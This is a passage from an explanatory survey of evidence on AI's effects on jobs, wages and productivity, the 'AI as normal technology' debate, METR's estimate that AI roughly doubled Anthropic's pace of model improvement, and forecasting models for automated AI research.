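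The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. These deserve some weight because AI can hardly explain the first part of the decline, which began in spring 2023. That September, fewer than one business in 25 used AI to produce goods or services. The estimate of missing jobs also depends on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. If that growth would have been 0.1 percentage points a year slower after 2019 than before, the estimate falls by about 230,000 jobs.

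Entry-level hiring is somewhat better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. A nationwide cause such as interest rates should affect both, unless it had a larger effect on the industries that use a lot of AI. It may well have, because technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and those years are part of the average.

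*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. The group exists to help workers adapt to AI, so it has some stake in the problem being real, but it is open about the other explanations in its report.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known study of young workers. Using payroll records, it found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall in this way. The study controlled for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, so the result can't be due to exposed workers happening to work at struggling firms. It can't rule out that firms had other reasons to stop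 hiring junior programmers in particular. Demand for programmers was already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole workforce that October and found no clear disruption. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT. Both results can be right, because people in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

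ThePrint reports that the unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 was 9.2% in September 2025, up 2.2 percentage points in a year. It also reports research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which found that young graduates now find jobs at roughly the same rate as young people who left education after high school. AI's effect on office work could explain this, but so could any other slowdown in white-collar hiring.

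Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, looked for an effect of AI on wages in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people ask Claude to do to identify the occupations where AI use is highest, then compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the heavily exposed occupations relative to the others, and they found no effect on employment. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The results also give some reason to doubt that AI was the cause. The largest decline, 24.3%, was among service workers, and top earners saw no significant effect, but one might expect AI to also affect the well-paid office workers who use it most.

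### GDP and the revenue of AI companies

GDP is a poor guide to whether AI makes anybody more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Imported equipment doesn't count, so if a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of that buys foreign chips, American GDP rises by only $40. Economists also find it hard to attribute productivity gains to AI, because productivity rises and falls with the business cycle, and firms often cut staff or reorganise when they buy new software.

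Revenue has grown much faster than use. OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than the number of users, because many people try a free product once, while customers who keep paying presumably get something from it. But some firms pay to experiment or because they worry about falling behind. And $20 billion is only about 0.2% of what American employers spend on wages, so a company can grow at a record pace long before it noticeably affects national output.

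### The case that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed is normal, and that better models will not close it quickly. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. The table here is based on one that Narayanan later used to set out the argument in slides for a World Bank conference.

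| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of productivity | Making an able model reliable |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concern about safety |
| Diffusion through organisations | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

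An invention has no economic effect until someone turns it into a product, and a model that does well on a test may still be a poor basis for a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. A product also has to work reliably outside the laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed account of the essay, repeats its example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

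Once a useful product exists, people have to learn what it is good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

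That example also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents. The guide goes on to say that use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users did not go through a long period of learning, because OpenAI had removed the need for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably count this as the hard work of building products, but OpenAI did it in a single release.

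The last stage is the slowest because it requires many people to change together. When factories first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came after owners rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own motor. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* notes that the effect of electric dynamos didn't show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide adds that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay. If a permit takes six months to approve, writing the application in an hour instead of a week lets construction start only about a week sooner.

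Slow adoption can also hold back invention, according to the essay, because developers learn from real use. The program AlphaZero took only three hours to become better at chess than any person in history, because it could practise against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because developers had to put them on real roads to find out what went wrong. The size of this effect depends on the job. Programming looks more like chess than driving does, since a computer can run the code and check the result.

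A scholar of technology reached a similar view from research on how people adopt new tools. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". A few enthusiasts show what is possible, others copy whatever works for them, and most people wait until the benefit is obvious.

The exception for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, has become more prominent. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they hardly discussed it because a better design can't overcome limits outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan had made the exception part of his main claim. He also observed that software engineers and AI researchers were adapting first.

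### Replies to the argument

*Lab vs. Life* suggests that people who expect fast progress are likely to answer that AI may be able to adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required jobs to change. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an agent might read a company's documents, connect itself to an old database and teach the staff how to use it. This would speed up learning and some of the reorganisation, but it would do less about the obstacles in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which include court cases, regulation and political opposition as well as old computer systems. For example, AI can write a legal brief faster, but the parties still have to wait for a hearing.

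Competition might spread AI even where existing firms are reluctant to adopt it. If a start-up with ten people and many AI agents can undercut a firm of 200, the larger firm's reluctance matters little. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which spread by disregarding taxi laws. Competition has the most effect where customers can switch easily and mistakes do little harm, so it will probably change advertising well before hospitals.

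Optimists also argue that OpenAI's revenue, which has been tripling every year, suggests adoption won't take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to a similar argument about user numbers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, because the first wave were curious people who try anything new. Revenue has not yet slowed like that in the figures OpenAI gave. If it kept tripling from $20 billion at the end of 2025, it would pass $1.6 trillion by the end of 2029, about a sixth of the current American wage bill, and the economic effect would be obvious without a careful study. If growth slows sharply well before then, the "normal technology" view will look stronger.

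A more basic reply is that past technologies did only part of a job. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues from the premises that there are some number of jobs, that AI will end up doing any job it does better than a human, and that it can do everything better than a human. The same reasoning applies to any new jobs AI creates, so people would never find work to move into.

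The argument is valid but doesn't establish how long the transition would take. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI "will end up" doing a job and still think it would take 30 years. A fast transition requires the further premise that a system able to do a whole job needs less reorganisation around it, which is plausible. If a tool drafts half of each report, a manager has to decide who checks the drafts and what the writers do with their spare time. But a system that reads its email, asks colleagues for what it needs and hands in finished work could fill a vacancy, and firms already know how to fill vacancies. They would still have to settle who is liable for its mistakes, and in fields such as medicine the law may require a licensed person. No current system fits this description. In Epoch AI's tests, the best models still produced work that staff would have rejected or revised.

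Some critics accept the essay's account of slow adoption but object to its tone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that benchmarks can mislead, that ability differs from reliability, and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that the essay uses these points to play down AI's impact.

Forecasts of job losses also depend heavily on how fast firms adopt AI. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. Their estimates range from six to 16 million, depending on the pace of adoption and how it affects demand for labour. They still think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

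### From tasks to output

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned the slow view into a number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is roughly

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Productivity here means how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

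AI could help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, and 0.199 × 0.23 gives 4.6%. For the cost saving, he averaged two early trials, one on writing and one on customer support, and got 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%. He thought even this might be too high, because the trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowered the overall result to 0.53% when he allowed for harder ones.

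| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in ordinary work are half those in the trials | 4.6% | 7.2% | 0.33% |
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every task exposed in 2024 | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with savings twice as large | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% |
| AI takes on half of all tasks and cuts their labour cost by 80% | 50% | 43% | About 21% |

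Sceptics mainly defend the 23%, which accounts for everything that happens between a model being able to do a task and a firm using it, so arguments about slow adoption apply to this figure. They can also question the saving, since people may spend the time they save checking the AI's work or producing longer documents that nobody needed. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, place their own expectations for AI's effect on labour at the more aggressive end of the range among economists.

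Moderates can accept the method but say that the inputs are out of date. The 19.9% reflects what people thought the models of 2023 could do. Newer estimates of exposure are not always higher, though. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) reports that the skills of current AI tools overlap with work worth 11.7% of American wages. Because this figure describes what AI could do, it should replace the 19.9%. Multiplied by the same 23% and 14.4%, it gives a gain of only about 0.39%, whereas putting it in place of the 4.6% would raise the gain to 1.7%.

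The time that workers say they save suggests a larger effect. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours and labour is a little over half of costs, the saving is already about 1.2% of total costs, nearly twice what Acemoglu expected by 2034. If only half of the reported time is real and turns into extra output, the gain is about 0.6%, which is still almost all of his ten-year gain in two years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect productivity to rise 1.4% within three years, although they mean output per worker, which can also rise because firms buy more equipment. But nine in ten of them have seen no effect yet. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, but the evidence against it is mostly people's estimates and expectations.

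Optimists think both inputs are too low. An AI that can do all office work would affect far more than 4.6% of tasks, and it would save most of the labour cost once it needed little checking. The last row of the table gives a gain of 21%, or about 2% a year, which would roughly double the usual growth of a rich economy. The formula is only a rough guide for changes that large, and it assumes that the people AI replaces find other productive work.

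They also object that the formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out drugs, materials or algorithms that nobody would otherwise have discovered. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, in which case the share of tasks AI can do in 2034 depends on how much it speeds up that research now.

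## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In the fullest attempt to measure this effect, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If both figures are right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on chips. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and one prominent critic thinks extra chips for experiments explain a good part of the gain.

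### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results for them.

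METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. By Epoch AI's index, that earlier period was already a fast one for the industry.

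METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

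According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's public August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

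### The index behind the estimate

The benchmark part of METR's case uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, because no single test works for long. An easy test cannot separate strong models, and a hard one cannot separate weak ones. The method gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

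expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise as ability exceeds difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes models it never released. METR dated these from the day most employees could use them, which shows progress that isn't visible from product launches alone. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

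The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A point on the index has no fixed size, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

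A few models also strongly influence the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise did not change. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that explanation harder to defend. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and it matched the data quite well. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than 1.9x.

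| What is measured | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic | About 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4x |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was and suggest a figure nearer 1.4x. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.9x could still be right and the other companies' scores would be a poor guide to real progress.

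### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed

Cotra works out how much AI would have to help researchers for Anthropic's progress to double. She measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training computation + growth from algorithms

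Suppose algorithms and training computation each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training computation still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much as before. If algorithms instead supplied two-thirds of progress at the start, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

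Researchers cannot find better algorithms by thinking alone. They have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, which gives a simple formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computation)

If computation for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithmic progress. Doubling the rate of progress takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.

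Ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic used to offset this by steadily hiring people and adding chips. At twice the pace, it uses up the easy ideas sooner, but its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10x, though it could plausibly be much more or less.

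She uses "10x" to mean that every researcher reads, thinks, talks and programs ten times as fast. That helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

The estimated uplift depends on the weight the formula gives labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises labour to the power 0.55 and computation to the power 0.45. With those weights, the estimate of 4 to 9 times falls to about 3.5 to 7.4 times. With a weight of only 0.4 on labour, it rises to 5.7 to 15.6 times. The uplift is large under any of these weights if AI alone caused the doubling, but the exact figure is unreliable.

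### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average in October was about 12x. Cotra notes that this is close to her 10x, but her range is wide enough to fit many other answers. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Reported speedups have risen quickly. In a LessWrong post, wunan discusses an earlier Anthropic report in which heavy users gave a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. One person who replied did not believe it. After Mythos Preview arrived in the spring, Anthropic's figure was 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast.

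People are bad at judging how much AI helps them work, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic's staff have better models, and speed usually rises more than value, but 12x is still far above those estimates.

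Tadepalli proposes a better question: what would researchers give up to keep their AI? Under Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers were 7 times as fast with AI would sooner lose 91% of its computation for experiments than lose the AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not accept that trade. OpenAI asked its own researchers something similar, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computation to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. If *u* is the uplift, the break-even point is

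*u*^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, so *u* ≈ 1.3

The 1.3x figure is far below 7x or 12x. But the question covered only the gain over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that already helped with research, so 1.3x understates AI's total contribution. For the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to provide an uplift of more than 5x, which seems unlikely. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI's researchers resemble Anthropic's.

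A staff survey can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest available answer to the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% therefore had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

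Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. Staff also read in the survey that it would help to rule out the danger. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and months of public use, not on the survey. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and closer attention to measures such as the efficiency of algorithms.

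### From more code to more research

Counting code measures output without relying on people's own sense of their speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity instead of quality.

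Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase in code would imply if each line were worth as much as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, a formula like Cotra's gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output per person. All of his models gave more than 2x. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

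AI often writes more lines of code than a person would for the same job, and people now build dashboards and extra tests that they would never have written by hand. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The table shows what the eightfold increase implies for overall progress, first at face value and then assuming that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a middle value from that trial. It uses Greenblatt's weights and assumes that algorithms supply half to two-thirds of progress.

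| | At face value | If AI's code is 1.83 times too long |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8x | 4.4x |
| Research output per person | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Overall progress | 1.4x to 1.5x | About 1.3x |

Most of the eightfold gain is lost, but the remaining acceleration is still substantial. The figures cover April to June, several months before METR's October estimate, and some stronger models came out in between. They also exclude any help with reading, planning or analysis. They would be too high if much of the new code were for products that don't contribute to research.

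### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's two figures into one, a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Their number fits a calculation in which AI's share applies on a multiplicative scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Other causes then account for 2^0.2, or about 1.15x, and the two factors multiply to give the full doubling. Adding 80% of the increase instead would give 1.8x, so the choice of method matters much less than either of METR's two inputs.

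| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% | Part due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50%. METR ruled out extra computation for training models, but not for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so he argues it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment computation speeds up overall progress by 1.24x with no additional help from AI, which is nearly a third of a doubling on the multiplicative scale.

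This is the most serious objection to the 80%, though Tadepalli infers the extra computation from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for what the company actually did. Some of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI deserves part of the credit for the progress those chips made possible. The division matters a great deal for a forecast, because a company can shift chips from other uses to experiments only until none are left.

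Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies to people who think a shortage of computation for experiments would stop faster researchers from speeding up progress. He argues that extra labour has already produced roughly a doubling without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest versions of their view. He assumes that labour produced the doubling, which Tadepalli disputes, and accepts that a shortage could still slow progress later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

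### Benchmarks, rival companies and secret evidence

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's index compared with Epoch AI's. This tuning would produce an acceleration only if it increased after October 2025, because steady tuning would raise every score without changing the trend. METR also looked at other evidence, including metrics from pre-training and reinforcement learning, but little of it is public.

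It is also unclear whether other companies have sped up as much. Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, which was well behind on public benchmarks six months earlier and has since largely caught up. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI were decisive, the company with the best internal models should widen its lead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it has not released, and a company can also catch up through more chips or better ideas.

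METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them because the hidden details have commercial value and competitors could use them to speed up their own research.

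There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. It had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. People are less likely to have gone looking for a conclusion they did not expect. Outsiders still cannot check the 80%, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

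Optimists rely on the assessment more than on any other recent measurement, because it suggests that AI is already helping to build its successors at a much higher rate than they had predicted. Moderates such as Tadepalli can accept that Anthropic has sped up but attribute less of the speedup to AI. Sceptics stress that the finding is limited to "well-specified tasks". Faster progress on those is weak evidence of faster progress on work where someone first has to decide what is worth doing, and models still did poorly at such work in METR's November tests.

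## How forecasting models turn trends into dates

METR estimates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but dating when AI will be able to do that research alone requires a forecast. Forecasters usually choose something measurable, extrapolate its growth, decide what level would count as the milestone, and adjust the result for whatever the calculation leaves out. The best-known model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project. In December 2025 it gave a date of around 2030 for the automated coder. When the project fitted the model to METR's findings in November 2026, it gave February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone. Changing the assumed shape of one curve can move such dates by many years, so the models are more useful for working out what follows from an assumption than for settling when AGI will arrive.

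### What to measure

The crudest version extrapolates the revenue of AI companies until it accounts for most of the world's output. In December 2025 the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and the figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion it has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes

ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) ≈ 6 years

The date is therefore around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

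Other forecasters started from the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson added the effect of AI automating research and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated numbers his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

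### Inside the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, AI progress depends on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of a company's coding. People and AI write the code for experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Multiplying the output of experiments by research taste gives total research effort. That effort improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

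Better algorithms also get harder to find. Writing *S* for the efficiency of the algorithms, the model uses

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5, a company that has made its algorithms four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. Progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

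The model has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Data support some of the values, and the rest are guesses by its authors. They run the model many times, each time drawing values from the ranges they find plausible, to produce a spread of dates.

They also have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Nobody can observe this, so they estimate it from a measure they expect to rise with effective compute. At first they used METR's time horizon, which meant guessing what horizon an automated coder would have. Kokotajlo's guess was three years of human work at 80% success, until he cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain. Lifland's was about 125 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from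 one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model ability. They extend that relationship and guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They prefer this measure because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide.

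### The uplift calculation

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so uplift minus 1 is the part that AI adds. The method assumes that this part grows exponentially. If uplift is *U*₀ now, has to reach *U*₁, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

months = *d* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling every five months and 20x for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

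5 × log₂(19) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Growth needed in uplift minus 1 | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19-fold | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 475-fold | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 95-fold | 33 months | May 2029 |
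| Uplift now is 4x | 6.3-fold | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 19-fold | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 19-fold | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 31-fold | 25 months | September 2028 |

Over the range of available estimates, today's uplift changes the date most. METR's second trial with programmers produced estimates of 1.04x and 1.2x, while Anthropic's staff reported 4x in April. The part that AI adds (the uplift minus 1) is 75 times as large at 4x as at 1.04x, and this difference moves the date by more than two and a half years. The required level matters least, because uplift rises quickly near the end of an exponential trend. Replacing 20x with the full model's median requirement of 32x adds less than four months.

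The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

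Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't affect the doubling time. If the true gains were always half the reported ones, they would still have grown 12-fold. The surveys are therefore a better guide to growth than to the present level, unless enthusiasm for AI has made the exaggeration worse.

In the full model, coding uplift accelerates as AI approaches the last tasks that people still do. In August Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gave, while his two co-authors had medians of January 2029 and January 2030. He had not worked out the results in advance, and was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three methods feed into the same model of research. He and his co-authors also acknowledge that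 they may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views.

Forecasters also use judgment to adjust the model's results. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. In August co-author Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% seemed too confident.

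### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic made the August forecasts outdated in less than three months. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of the 1.7x acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
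|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point of model ability adds | July or December 2027 |
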